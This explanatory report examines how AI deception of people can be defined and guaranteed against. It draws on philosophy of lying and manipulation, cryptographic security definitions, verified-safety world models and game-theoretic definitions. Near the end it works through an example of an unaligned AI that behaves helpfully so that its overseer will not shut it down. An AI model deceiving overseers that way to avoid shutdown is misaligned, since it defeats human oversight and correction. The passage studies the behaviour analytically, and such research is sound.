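# Defining AI deception of people: why the definition needs a model of human beliefs, and where that model can come from

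## What a guarantee against deception must refer to

To deceive someone is, roughly, to make them believe something false. Philosophers disagree about the details. The dictionary definition, "to cause to believe what is false", also covers a white object that looks red in a certain light, and many philosophers want to reserve the word for intentional acts. But every definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) refers to what somebody ends up believing or failing to believe.

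People now ask conversational AI systems for advice and act on the answers, so a developer may want to promise, and a regulator may want to check, that a system does not deceive its users. Whether the system deceived a reader depends on what the reader concluded from its words. The developer can record every word the system sends, but nobody can record the reader's conclusions in the same way.

A claim of non-deception depends on some description of the reader. In this report, the *target* is the person a system may have deceived, and a *human model* is any description that predicts what a person believes or how a message changes it. A human model can be a one-line rule ("customers take the label literally") or a trained neural network. A *non-deception guarantee* is a claim, backed by a proof or a test, that a system's outputs deceive people at most to a stated degree under stated assumptions.

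### What a guarantee consists of

Cryptographers have thought hard about how to state such claims. *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, by Katz and Lindell, gives a template for defining security: a scheme is secure if no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break. The break might be learning something about an encrypted message. The power covers what the adversary can observe and how much computing it can do. Cryptographers assume nothing about the adversary's strategy in the definition, because nobody can foresee every strategy. They then state their assumptions exactly (usually that some mathematical problem is hard) and prove that the scheme meets the definition if those assumptions hold.

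Every guarantee has four parts: a property, a class of behaviours or situations over which the property holds, a list of assumptions, and a proof or, failing that, a test. The property is easy to get wrong. Katz and Lindell report that students who try to define secure encryption often begin with "no adversary can find the secret key". But a scheme that ignores the key and outputs the original message satisfies that definition. The students' next attempt, "no adversary can find the message", allows a scheme that reveals nine-tenths of an employment contract, including the salary. Katz and Lindell go through four unsatisfactory definitions before reaching one that works: no adversary can compute any function of the message from its encrypted form.

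A system can satisfy the definition of non-deception that most people would write first, "the system never states a falsehood," and still mislead everyone who talks to it.

How hard a property is to check depends on what it is a property of. Suppose the owner of a file wants to know whether anyone has altered it. *Secure Hash Standard* (Dang, 2015) specifies algorithms that turn a message into a short string, called a digest, which can be used to detect changes. The owner computes the file's digest today, stores it safely, and computes it again a year later. If the two digests differ, the file has changed. If they match, she can conclude that it hasn't, assuming nobody can construct a different file with the same digest. She needs only the file's bits, the stored digest and the algorithm, and the result doesn't depend on who reads the file or what they think of it.

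Bit-level guarantees can fail too. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes how its researchers used one of its models in July 2026 to significantly weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme. No production system was at risk, but confidence in HAWK had rested on the assumption that it was harder to attack than it is. Katz and Lindell give an example from smart cards. The cards' encryption came with a sound proof, but an attacker could recover the key by measuring how much power a card drew while it worked, which the definition of security didn't account for. These assumptions were at least about mathematics and hardware, whereas a guarantee that a reader won't end up with a false belief needs assumptions about the reader.

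### Pinsk and Minsk

An old joke shows why. Two men meet on a train from Moscow. Trofim asks Pavel where he is going, and Pavel answers that he is going to Pinsk. Trofim calls him a liar: Pavel says Pinsk so that Trofim will think he is going to Minsk, when Trofim knows perfectly well that he is going to Pinsk. (In the version that the Jewish Review of Books prints, the train is in Galicia and the towns are Cracow and Lemberg.)

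Trofim sees through the trick, if there was one. If he had been a little less clever and a little more suspicious, and had concluded that Pavel was going to Minsk, then according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on lying, Pavel would have deceived him with a sentence that was both true and sincere. This is called a double bluff, and a trusting hearer would have learned the truth from the same words.

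| Pavel's message | What the hearer expects of Pavel | Hearer's resulting belief | Truth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "To Pinsk" | He tells the truth | Pinsk | Pinsk | True belief |
| "To Pinsk" | He names the wrong town | Minsk | Pinsk | False belief |
| "To Pinsk" | He tries a double bluff | Pinsk | Pinsk | True belief |
| "To Minsk" | He tells the truth | Minsk | Pinsk | False belief |
| "To Minsk" | He names the wrong town | Pinsk | Pinsk | True belief |

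The first two rows contain the same sentence, so any test that takes only the sentence as input must give them the same verdict. Adding the facts as input does not help, because Pavel is going to Pinsk in both. Conversely, the false statement in the bottom row leaves a distrustful hearer with a true belief. If the aim is to prevent false beliefs, a filter that blocked false statements and passed true ones would therefore get two of the five rows wrong.

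The assumption that users mostly take the system at its word is itself a model of human beliefs, so somebody should write it down and check it. It may well be right for many systems and many questions, and where it is, the second row rarely matters in practice.

### The world, the system and the person

A full definition of deception may mention the state of the world (where Pavel is going), the state of the system (what Pavel knows and wants) and the state of the person (what Trofim believes before and after). Much AI research considers only the world and the system. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) distinguishes absolute falsehoods from known falsehoods, which contradict what the model itself believes. A language model that gives a wrong answer about an event after its training data ends has produced an absolute falsehood, but no detector of dishonesty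 should be expected to catch it. *Telling FIBS* (2026) likewise aims to detect "knowing falsehoods" and expressly excludes statements that are misleading but true.

This is a sensible way to make the research problem manageable, since the researcher has to guess only at the machine's psychology. But *Telling FIBS* acknowledges that it is difficult to say in general whether a model believes something. It relies on indirect criteria, for instance that the model has done well on training data that it could not have predicted well without learning the fact in question. Any test that checks whether speakers believe what they say would miss Pavel's double bluff, because he does believe what he says.

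If Pavel *wants* Trofim to think of Minsk, that wish is a fact about Pavel, and a definition could rule it out without anyone examining Trofim. But the wish is about Trofim's belief, so establishing it requires showing that Pavel had some idea of how Trofim would react. The wish also shows only an attempt to deceive. Philosophers call "deceive" a success verb, which means Pavel has not deceived Trofim until Trofim has the false belief. This section is about the state of the person who might be deceived.

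### Degrees of belief

The table treats belief as all or nothing, but belief usually comes in degrees. Philosophers and statisticians call a degree of belief a *credence* and write it as a number from 0 to 1. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone who is 80% confident of something has a credence of 0.8 in it. A person's credence before a message arrives is the *prior*, and the credence afterwards is the *posterior*. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for getting from the prior to the posterior, weighs each possibility by how likely the message would have been if that possibility were true.

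Suppose Trofim has noticed that most people in the carriage get off at Pinsk, so his prior for Pinsk is 0.6 and for Minsk 0.4. He also thinks there is a 0.9 chance that Pavel names his real destination, whichever it is. When Pavel says "Pinsk":

- weight for Pinsk: 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54
- weight for Minsk: 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04
- posterior for Pinsk: 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04) ≈ 0.93

If Trofim instead distrusts Pavel and sees only a 0.2 chance that he names the real destination, the weights become 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The posterior for Pinsk is then 0.12 / 0.44 ≈ 0.27, so the same answer that raised his belief from 0.6 to 0.93 when he trusted Pavel now lowers it. If he thinks Pavel is equally likely to name either town, his belief stays at 0.6.

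Trofim's prior matters as well as his trust in Pavel. If a distrustful Trofim starts with a probability of 0.95 on Pinsk, perhaps because he has glimpsed the luggage label, he ends at about 0.83. Pavel has moved him away from the truth, but he still expects Pinsk. Whether this is deception depends on whether the definition counts any movement away from the truth or only a belief that ends up on the wrong side. Either choice is defensible, but anyone stating a guarantee has to choose one.

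The model of the human in this calculation consists of two numbers and Bayes' rule, and changing one of the numbers reverses the conclusion. Real people may not follow Bayes' rule, so using it is also an assumption.

### Guarantees relative to a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is the most developed proposal for giving AI systems guarantees like those in cryptography. It describes a family of approaches with three components. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not.

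Pavel's case illustrates why the world model is needed. Without one, a verifier can check only relations between inputs and outputs, such as whether the system ever sends a particular string in response to a particular question. People usually care about what happens in the world after the string is sent. If the outcome they care about is someone's belief, the world model must include that person.

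Dalrymple and colleagues mention truthfulness as something one might wish to specify, but list "never lies" among the properties that are hard to formalise. They expect that the world model will often have to include human behaviour, and doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both highly accurate and open to inspection, since such a model would itself amount to a general artificial intelligence.

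To get round this, their world model can list a *set* of possible behaviours for each person instead of predicting one, and the verifier must then show that the specification holds for every member of the set. This works well when a car must avoid a pedestrian who might step either way, but less well for Pavel. If the set contains both the trusting and the distrustful hearer, "Pinsk" misleads one and "Minsk" misleads the other, so nothing he says about his destination meets the specification. He could stay silent, or show his ticket, provided that every hearer in the set trusts tickets. Cryptographers can demand security against every adversary within a stated power, but a speaker who must not mislead any conceivable listener can say very little, so somebody has to decide which listeners to include.

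Critics of the proposal attacked its world model. *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that the approach only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the world model matches the world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* adds that even physics, chemistry and biology lack anything like the complete symbolic rules that strong proofs would need, and psychology is surely no better placed. Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, accurate world models must be possible. By that reasoning, a system able to mislead people at will must predict them rather well, but the person checking the system may not have access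 to those predictions or any reason to trust them.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that such techniques could not yet give strong assurances about the behaviour of the most advanced systems. Dalrymple directed a British government programme along these lines, Safeguarded AI, at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In November 2025, he explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that AI was advancing faster than he had planned for and that the programme would change course. In May 2026 his successor, Ammann, published a revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, which moves £18 million from training specialised AI models to general tools for mathematical modelling and proof. It also gives up on early international agreement that powerful AI should reach the public only through verified "gatekeepers". The £59 million programme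 now concentrates its applications on cybersecurity, with £22 million for eight projects, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

ARIA says it changed course because of the pace of AI progress, not because people are hard to model. But the properties that matter in secure software are mostly like whether a file has been altered, so the new course does little to advance guarantees of harder properties such as non-deception. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which humans will have to audit carefully. In a guarantee of non-deception, the model of humans is one of those assumptions, and probably the weakest.

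One remaining question is who or what supplies the human model. The developer might assume an ideal reasoner, survey actual users, borrow a standard from the law, or extract a model from an AI system, and these options will sometimes give different results for Trofim.

The other question is what happens if the model is wrong. In a simple case given by Dalrymple and colleagues, the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, so a property proved over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each message in a conversation counts as a step, an error rate of 1% lowers that bound to about 37% after a hundred messages. Calculating the bound requires knowing ε, which a good average score for prediction does not supply. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warns that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because a model's errors can lead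 to unsafe decisions. For example, a human model could be right about nearly everyone but wrong about the few distrustful passengers who would go to Minsk because they were given a true answer.

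## What has to happen in the deceived person's mind

The definition of deception that the guarantee uses determines what a human model must predict. The *target-belief condition* is the part of a definition that states what must be true of the target's beliefs for deception to have occurred. Philosophers have mostly worked out such conditions by proposing definitions, finding cases they get wrong, and revising the definitions to fix them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on lying and deception goes through the revisions in order and ends with a definition so broad that it covers accidents and silence. Most of the revisions change what one would have to find out about the target to apply the definition.

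### Causing a false belief

Under the dictionary definition of deceiving, "to cause to believe what is false", we need a human model to determine both what the target believes now and whether the message caused that belief. People already hold many false beliefs before a conversation starts, so a survey that finds false beliefs among a system's users does not by itself show that the system caused them.

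Many philosophers find this definition too broad, because people can cause false beliefs by accident. For example, Steffi tells Paul, correctly, that there is a talk on "Lewis and the Christians" on Friday. She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks the talk is about C. S. Lewis. Steffi has deceived Paul under the dictionary definition, but not under what the encyclopedia calls the traditional definition, which requires *intentionally* causing a false belief that one knows or believes to be false.

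The new condition concerns Steffi. Paul must still have a false belief that she caused. A developer who adopts the traditional definition therefore needs the same model of human beliefs as before, plus some account of what the system was aiming at.

Simpson (1992), in *Lying, Liars and Language*, judges whether the target's belief is false by comparing it with what the deceiver believes, rather than with the facts. If I think the earth is round and persuade you that it is flat, I have deceived you, even if the earth later turns out to be flat. Under this definition, a badly informed speaker could deceive someone into believing the truth.

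Thomas Carson loosened the condition on the deceiver. Suppose Michael has no opinion about whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, when in fact it is dangerous. The traditional definition does not count this as deception, because Michael does not believe that what he is telling her is false. Carson requires only that Michael intentionally cause the false belief and not believe it to be true himself. In another case, Alyce puts a fake rabbit in a garden where a shy real one lives, to make sure that Evelyn will think she sees a rabbit. Evelyn phones to say that she sees one. She is looking at the fake rabbit, but Alyce has no way of knowing that.

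Carson's version requires the same facts about the target as the traditional one, but those facts matter more. What Michael said doesn't contradict what he thought, so the case against him rests on his purpose, Gertrude's belief and the state of the bridge. This is relevant to language models, which can answer a question confidently even when it is hard to find anything one would call the model's own view on it.

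### Keeping a false belief in place

In "The Intent to Deceive" (1977), the starting point for much of this literature, Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan pointed out that one can deceive people without changing their minds. If Gertrude already thinks the bridge is safe and is about to learn otherwise, Michael can deceive her by keeping her from finding out. This counts as deception because she would have given up the belief if he had not acted. Carson agrees, and his definition covers causing someone to "persist in believing" a falsehood.

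Comparing people's beliefs before and after a message doesn't reveal whether the message kept them from giving up a false belief. Suppose 60 of 100 villagers think a dangerous bridge is safe. The company that runs it sends them a reassuring letter on the day the local paper prints an engineer's warning, and a week later 60 of them still think so. In a similar village, where people got the newspaper but no letter, the number fell from 60 to 20. The letter has kept about 40 people in a false belief, though we can't tell from the figures which 40.

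A human model for this condition must predict what the target would have believed without the message, which nobody can observe once the target has received it. The encyclopedia also mentions a weaker version, in which it is enough that the target would have been more likely to lose the belief without the message. For that version, the model must also estimate probabilities.

### How the belief came about

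Suppose Andrew operates on Ben's brain, and Ben wakes up believing that there are vampires in England. Andrew has intentionally caused a belief he knows to be false, yet it sounds wrong to say that he deceived Ben. Nor would Andrew deceive Ben by causing the belief with an electric shock or a drug. Mahon (2007) argues in *A Definition of Deceiving* that Ben's agency is missing from these cases. Mahon's definition requires the deceiver to bring about evidence on the basis of which the target acquires or keeps the false belief.

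The evidence must also be the deceiver's own work. Andrew does not deceive Ben by getting him to read somebody else's book about English vampires, but he does if he wrote the book himself for that purpose. This is awkward for anyone who wants to hold search tools to a standard of not deceiving people, because a tool that steers Ben to other people's misleading books would not deceive him, at least on a strict reading.

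Mahon's condition is the first that depends on *why* the target believes something. Two readers of the same advertisement may both conclude that a medicine works, one because the advertisement cites a trial that never took place and the other because she has seen the brand name so often that it feels trustworthy. Only the first clearly bases her belief on false evidence, but a human model could predict both beliefs perfectly without distinguishing the readers.

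Mahon disagrees with Carson about the bridge because he requires the deceiver to know or correctly believe that the belief is false. But one can accept the evidence condition without this restriction. Wehofsits (2023), in *The relationship between self‐deception and other‐deception*, requires the deceiver to provide evidence she thinks is fake or insufficient for a belief she thinks is false or is not convinced of.

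### Lost truths, silence and accidents

All these conditions involve a false belief. Chisholm and Feehan also count cases where the target loses a true belief or never gets one. For example, someone might distract a forgetful person at the right moment so that a memory disappears for good, or hide a section of the newspaper so that somebody never learns of an earthquake abroad. They also count omissions, such as failing to correct a child who believes in Santa Claus. That makes four possible effects on the target, each of which the deceiver can cause or merely allow. Finally, they hold that none of this has to be intentional, so Steffi's case counts as deception after all.

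The definitions disagree about ordinary cases. In the table, "cause to believe" means causing a new belief, and Carson's definition includes his clause about persisting in a belief.

| Case | Dictionary | Traditional | Carson | Mahon | Chisholm and Feehan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steffi's ambiguous "Lewis" | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Michael, who has no view, vouches for the bridge | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
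| A forged safety report stops Gertrude from giving up a false belief | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Andrew operates on Ben's brain | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Someone hides the newspaper | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Omissions make the model of human beliefs much harder to build. To decide whether an act deceived someone, we compare what she believes with what she would have believed if the speaker had kept quiet. For an omission, we compare it with what she would have believed if the speaker had spoken up, and we need a separate comparison for each thing the speaker could have mentioned. Every answer leaves out nearly everything, so on Chisholm and Feehan's definition almost every answer deceives someone about something.

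The usual reply is that keeping someone ignorant is not deceiving them. A person who doesn't know the capital of Estonia is in a different state of mind from one who thinks it is Riga. In the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, a company erases its clients' memories of old relationships, which makes them ignorant without making them mistaken. Chisholm and Feehan admit that Augustine and Aquinas did not call hiding the truth deception.

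The reply seems right, but a guarantee still has to cover silence, because people draw conclusions from what they are not told. A patient asks her doctor about a drug's side effects, and the doctor names three of the four. She will probably conclude, falsely, that there are only three, and if the doctor intended this, even the traditional definition applies. *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* (Cohen, 2023) takes a middle position from Carson, that withholding information can deceive when there is a clear expectation, promise or professional duty to provide it. Either way, the human model has to cover what the target expects to be told.

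In *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It*, Fehige and Wessels (2019) add weakening a true belief and strengthening a false one to the list of effects. Both are possible only if belief comes in degrees.

### Lying depends on the liar

A lie can happen without any of these effects. On the traditional definition, to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending them to believe it. If Sophie says she got no homework and Nicole doesn't believe her, Sophie has still lied. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, tells his guards that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks the comrade is somewhere else, but the guards go to the cemetery and find him there. Ibbieta lied to them, and they ended up with a true belief about where the man was.

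The traditional definition still mentions the listener's belief, as something that the liar intends. Carson, Jennifer Saul, Roy Sorensen, Don Fallis and Andreas Stokke have argued that a lie does not require even that intention. In one of Carson's examples, a dean never punishes a student for cheating unless the student admits it. A student who has cheated denies it, knowing that the dean won't believe him. He does not intend to deceive the dean, yet he seems to be lying. Carson's other example is a witness who gives false testimony out of fear of the defendant's friends and doesn't hope that anyone in court will believe it.

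These philosophers disagree about what makes such statements lies:

- Carson's liar makes a false statement that he does not believe, in a setting where he *warrants* it, meaning that he guarantees its truth to the listener.
- For Saul, it is enough that the speaker says something she believes false and takes herself to be in such a setting.
- Sorensen defines lying simply as asserting what one does not believe.
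- Fallis requires an intention to communicate something false by saying it.
- Stokke's liar proposes that something he believes false become common ground, which means that everyone treats it as true for the purposes of the conversation, whatever they privately think.

Jörg Meibauer thinks that the student does intend to deceive, and Jennifer Lackey argues that he is being deceptive because he intends to conceal information. The encyclopedia's entry raises a different problem for Carson: if the student knows that the dean already knows the truth, it is hard to see how he can be guaranteeing anything. A guarantee about AI deception can largely ignore the dispute over intention, because an intention to deceive is also a fact about the speaker. On either account, the student could have lied whatever the dean ended up believing.

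A ban on lying therefore needs a much smaller model of people than a ban on deception, but it still needs some model, because it depends on what a statement means to the people who hear it. When Shakespeare's Mark Antony says that Brutus is an honourable man, the crowd understands the opposite, and Fallis does not count it as a lie. When a servant says that Madam is not at home, visitors used to the custom understand that she doesn't want to see them. For Simpson, a liar must also ask for the listener's trust, and if the listener doesn't recognise this, the speaker has only intended to lie. How people take a remark is usually easier to establish than what they go on to believe.

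### Misleading with the truth

John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her old boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also went on a date with him the night before.

Mary is *paltering*, or trying to mislead someone with true statements. An academic palters by booking a hotel room as "Dr." so that the staff will take them for a physician, who would typically be richer. Bill Clinton did too when he said "There is no improper relationship", if he meant people to conclude that there had never been one. Some writers use the word only when the attempt succeeds. Even the traditional definition counts successful paltering as deception.

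A ban on lies does not cover Mary's answer, because she believes what she says, as Pavel did on the train. She never says that she hasn't seen Valentino, which would be false. John infers it because he assumes that she is answering his question, and so takes her news of an illness to mean no.

Some philosophers, including Meibauer, would also call a true statement a lie if it implies something the speaker believes false. A guarantee could use this broader definition, but enforcing it requires knowing what listeners will take a statement to imply. If John knew that Mary always visits sick friends, he might take the same words to mean yes. A ban on lies in this broader sense therefore needs the model of human beliefs that a narrower ban mostly avoids.

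Deception does not require a statement. Kant's example is a man who packs his suitcase where others can see him, so that they will think he is leaving on a journey. People also deceive by wearing a wedding ring, asking a question or staying silent at the right moment.

### Manipulation and the standard of good reasoning

Most philosophers place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about what it is. The simplest idea is that it bypasses the target's reason. The standard example is a subliminal advertisement that makes people buy a drink without thinking, though real ones probably don't work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), hardly any everyday manipulation is like this. Someone who gives in to a guilt trip, for example, has thought about it, perhaps for days.

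A popular fix is to define manipulation as *hidden* influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition covers framing tricks and gaslighting, but it leaves out a teenager's nagging for a new phone, which is manipulative but not hidden. Widening the definition to any non-rational influence makes it too broad, because it then covers graphic smoking warnings and dressing up for a job interview.

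Other accounts focus on damage to the target's reasoning. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons for action by *using* their capacity to reason. Robert Noggle defined manipulative action in 1996 as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not fit the situation, and attention if it dwells too much on something that matters little to the choice. On Noggle's view, deception is manipulation in which the faulty state is a belief.

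A human model that covers only beliefs can therefore miss manipulation completely. In an example from Cohen, a mother dislikes a decision her daughter has made, and reproaches her by recalling how hard it was to raise her. The decision is trivial and none of the mother's business. The daughter sees exactly what her mother is doing and gives in anyway. She need not have acquired any false belief, so a test that compares her beliefs with the truth would not detect the manipulation.

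Detecting this kind of influence requires a standard of good reasoning as well as a prediction of what people will do. Patients seem more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% survive it than if they hear that 10% die. A model of the patients can predict how many more will agree, but the prediction does not show which group decided well. Judging that requires knowing how much a 10% risk of death should matter to a given patient, and a model trained only on what patients do would not contain that information.

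Philosophers have not settled which standard to use. Candidates include the reasons a person actually has, the reasons she thinks she has, and her own interests, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards accounts of this type as hard to evaluate until someone chooses a standard. Philosophers also disagree about whose judgement counts. Noggle and Claudia Mills look at what the *influencer* regards as a bad reason, while Jason Hanna looks at what really is one. Suppose a sincere astrologer cites a horoscope to persuade a friend to sell her house. He has not manipulated her on Noggle's and Mills's accounts, but he may have on Hanna's.

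### False beliefs without deception?

The standard of good reasoning matters for deception too if Cohen (2018) is right. *Manipulation and Deception* argues that some acts intentionally cause false beliefs without being deceptive. For example, a drug company makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm, and customers wrongly conclude that the blue pills are stronger than a rival's otherwise identical orange ones. Similarly, a seller makes a house smell of fresh pine, and buyers overestimate its value. Cohen sees no untruth in the colour of the pills, and therefore no deception, because pills must have some colour and a colour is neither true nor false.

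His most useful case involves words. One shop prices a coat at $100 and adds a $3 surcharge for credit cards. The shop next door prices the same coat at $103 and gives a $3 discount for cash. (The prices are added here for illustration.) Both shops charge $100 for cash and $103 for credit cards, but most people will think the second shop is cheaper, as its owner intends.

Cohen explains the difference by where the error enters. A deceiver feeds false information into a judgement that is otherwise working normally. A manipulator leaves the information alone and makes the judgement work badly, for instance by triggering a bias or overwhelming someone with detail. Cohen counts what a competent listener would normally take a remark to mean as part of the information, so Mary has deceived John, while the shop owner has only manipulated his customers. Cohen thinks the difference matters morally,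 because there is always something wrong with deception, whereas much manipulation is harmless or even kind.

Krstić and Saville (2019) reply to Cohen in *Deception (Under Uncertainty) as a Kind of Manipulation* that deception under uncertainty need not add a false premise to the victim's reasoning, and that some manipulation uses a person's reasoning without interfering with it. They conclude that such deception is covert manipulation. Fallis (2024), in *Deceiving versus manipulating*, accepts that non-deceptive manipulation can cause false beliefs, and thinks this is even more common than Cohen suggests, especially online. But he holds that Cohen's definition wrongly excludes clear cases of deception. He proposes using evidence to distinguish deception from other manipulation, and denies that deception is morally worse.

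Krstić renewed his criticism in 2024, in a reply that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites. The main question is whether one act can both impair someone's judgement and give her misleading evidence, and it seems that it can. The words "cash discount" exploit a bias, but they are also a sign that shoppers reasonably associate with low prices. If one act can do both, then showing that it exploits a bias does not show that it isn't deceptive, and there is no need to give up the traditional definition.

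The dispute matters in practice for guarantees of non-deception. A guarantee in Cohen's sense allows a shopping assistant to leave most of its users with a false belief about which shop is cheaper, as long as it does so through framing. Such a guarantee is also harder to check, because the checker must trace each false belief either to what the message conveyed or to a lapse in the reader's judgement, and identifying a lapse requires a standard for how the reader should have reasoned. The traditional definition requires less of the human model, but it may count the colour of a pill as deception.

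Cohen has since argued, in a 2025 book, that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions defines manipulation. Anne Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes we can do without a definition, by identifying the specific feature of an influence that people object to and asking whether influence of that sort is a problem. Promising that a system will not invent deadlines or play on a user's guilt is more modest than promising that it will not manipulate anyone. It also requires a less detailed model of people, since an invented deadline is false whoever reads it.

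## How AI research defines deception, with and without the person's beliefs

Philosophers define deception in terms of the deceiver's beliefs and intentions, but researchers disagree about whether AI systems have either. Most definitions written for AI therefore replace the deceiver's mental states with something easier to observe, such as what the system does or what its training rewards. The definitions differ more on whether a person must end up with a false belief. Some researchers keep this condition, and others drop it to make the definition testable.

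### Belief as a way of acting

*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) translates each part of Carson's definition into mathematics. A *structural causal game* is a diagram in which arrows connect variables. Some variables describe the environment, some are decisions that belong to a particular player, and some are utilities, which measure how well each player does. Each player picks the policy with the highest expected utility, where a policy is a rule for making decisions based on what the player can observe.

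Such a diagram contains no beliefs, so Ward and colleagues infer them from behaviour. They use what philosophers call *acceptance*: to accept a proposition is to act as though it were true, whatever one privately thinks. In their definition, an agent believes a proposition if

- it acts as though it knows that the proposition is true, and
- it would have acted differently had it known that the proposition was false.

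The second condition is needed because some behaviour is not evidence of belief. A man who carries an umbrella every day acts as though it will rain, but he would carry it whatever the forecast. A signaller deceives a target about a proposition if the signaller intends to bring about the target's decision, the target believes the proposition, the proposition is false, and the signaller does not believe it. Intending to bring about a decision means that influencing it was the signaller's reason for acting, so the signaller would have done something else if the effect had already been assured.

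Their main example is a war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. The defender knows its type, but the attacker doesn't. The defender chooses to defend or retreat, and the attacker sees that choice and decides whether to attack. The attacker gets 1 for attacking a weak defender or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The defender gets 2 for not being attacked, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

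Suppose that the defender always defends and the attacker attacks only those who retreat. Neither can gain by switching to another policy alone:

- A strong defender gets 3, the highest possible score.
- A weak defender gets 2 by defending. If it retreated, the attacker would attack and it would get 1.
- An attacker who sees a defence has learned nothing, because every defender defends. Holding back earns 0.9 on average and attacking earns 0.1.

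To find out whether a weak defender has deceived the attacker, we imagine a second game, identical except that the attacker can see whether the defender is strong. In that game he attacks weak defenders and spares strong ones. In the real game he never attacks. That is how he would act if he knew that every defender was strong, and he would have attacked had he known that this one was weak, so by the definition he believes that the defender is strong. When the defender is weak, his belief is false. The weak defender defends in order to prevent the attack, since it would retreat and collect 3 if attackers never attacked. It also does not believe that it is strong, because it would defend either way. The weak defender has therefore deceived the attacker.

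That last step is a little odd, because a strong defender would also defend either way. By the same test, it doesn't believe that it is strong, although it knows that it is. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour may not be enough to identify beliefs and intentions.

Under the definition, misleading someone by accident is not deception. Suppose a submarine crew sends the true location of a minefield, but noise garbles the message. Or suppose a tennis umpire whose eyesight is 99% accurate calls a ball in when it was out. Both leave someone with a false belief, but the crew did not intend to, and the umpire believed the call was correct.

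The definition needs a model of the human to predict what he would do in the second game, which nobody plays. In the example, we can work out what the attacker would have done because we know his utilities and assume that he maximises them. This is harder with real people. Suppose a chatbot tells a man that a supplement improves memory, which it doesn't, and he buys some. If he would not have bought it had he known the truth, then by this definition he had a false belief, which is the first half of what we need to show that the chatbot deceived him. If he would have bought it anyway because his wife recommends it, then by the same definition he doesn't believe the claim, even if he repeats it to everyone he meets. We only see what he does after hearing the claim, so we have to guess what he would have done had he known the truth.

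The guess also has to cover what the attacker wants. If catching a weak defender in the war game is worth 10 to him instead of 1, then when the defender defends, he can expect 0.1 × 10 = 1 from attacking and 0.9 from holding back, so he attacks. He still thinks there is a 90% chance that the defender is strong, but he no longer counts as believing that the defender is strong.

An earlier paper by the same researchers, *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022), discusses beliefs but leaves them out of its definition. It defines when a player has an *incentive* to deceive. Roughly, the player gains by influencing the target's decision, but would have no such incentive if the target could see the truth, and the target would then decide differently. In the main example, an AI system is equally likely to be aligned with its overseer's preferences or not,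 and the overseer decides whether to shut it down. An unaligned system loses 1 point by helping people and gains 10 if it stays on, so it helps and scores 9. If it acted unhelpfully, it would gain 1 point for the act but lose 10 for being shut down. The overseer sees every system help, so she never shuts one down. She would shut down the unaligned systems if she could tell which they were. Even without beliefs, the analysis still assumes an overseer who has known preferences and always makes the best available choice.

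### Definitions borrowed from animal signals

Biologists who study mimicry and bluffing face a similar problem, since they can rarely say what an animal intends. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, took a definition from work on animal communication by Searcy and Nowicki and adjusted it for AI. A system deceives a person if

1. the person registers something, Y, from the system, which may include the system's silence;
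2. the person responds in a way that benefits the system and would be appropriate if Y meant X; and
3. X is not the case.

The biologists excluded silence from their definition of deception because animals rarely owe each other information. Kenton and colleagues included it because an AI system is supposed to cooperate with its user.

They call this *functional* rather than intentional deception. The condition about benefit separates deception from error, as intention does in other definitions. Developers choose a system's training objective, so they can check whether the person's response increases the system's reward. A false statement that doesn't increase the reward is a mistake. White lies count as deception, because the definition doesn't depend on whether the person was better off.

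We no longer need to know what the system was thinking, but "appropriate if Y meant X" is a claim about the person. To apply it, we must decide what Y means to her and which responses would make sense given that meaning. If a chatbot says that a restaurant is "popular" and she books a week ahead, her response is appropriate if the word means that tables are scarce. But if she always books a week ahead, the booking shows nothing about how she understood the word.

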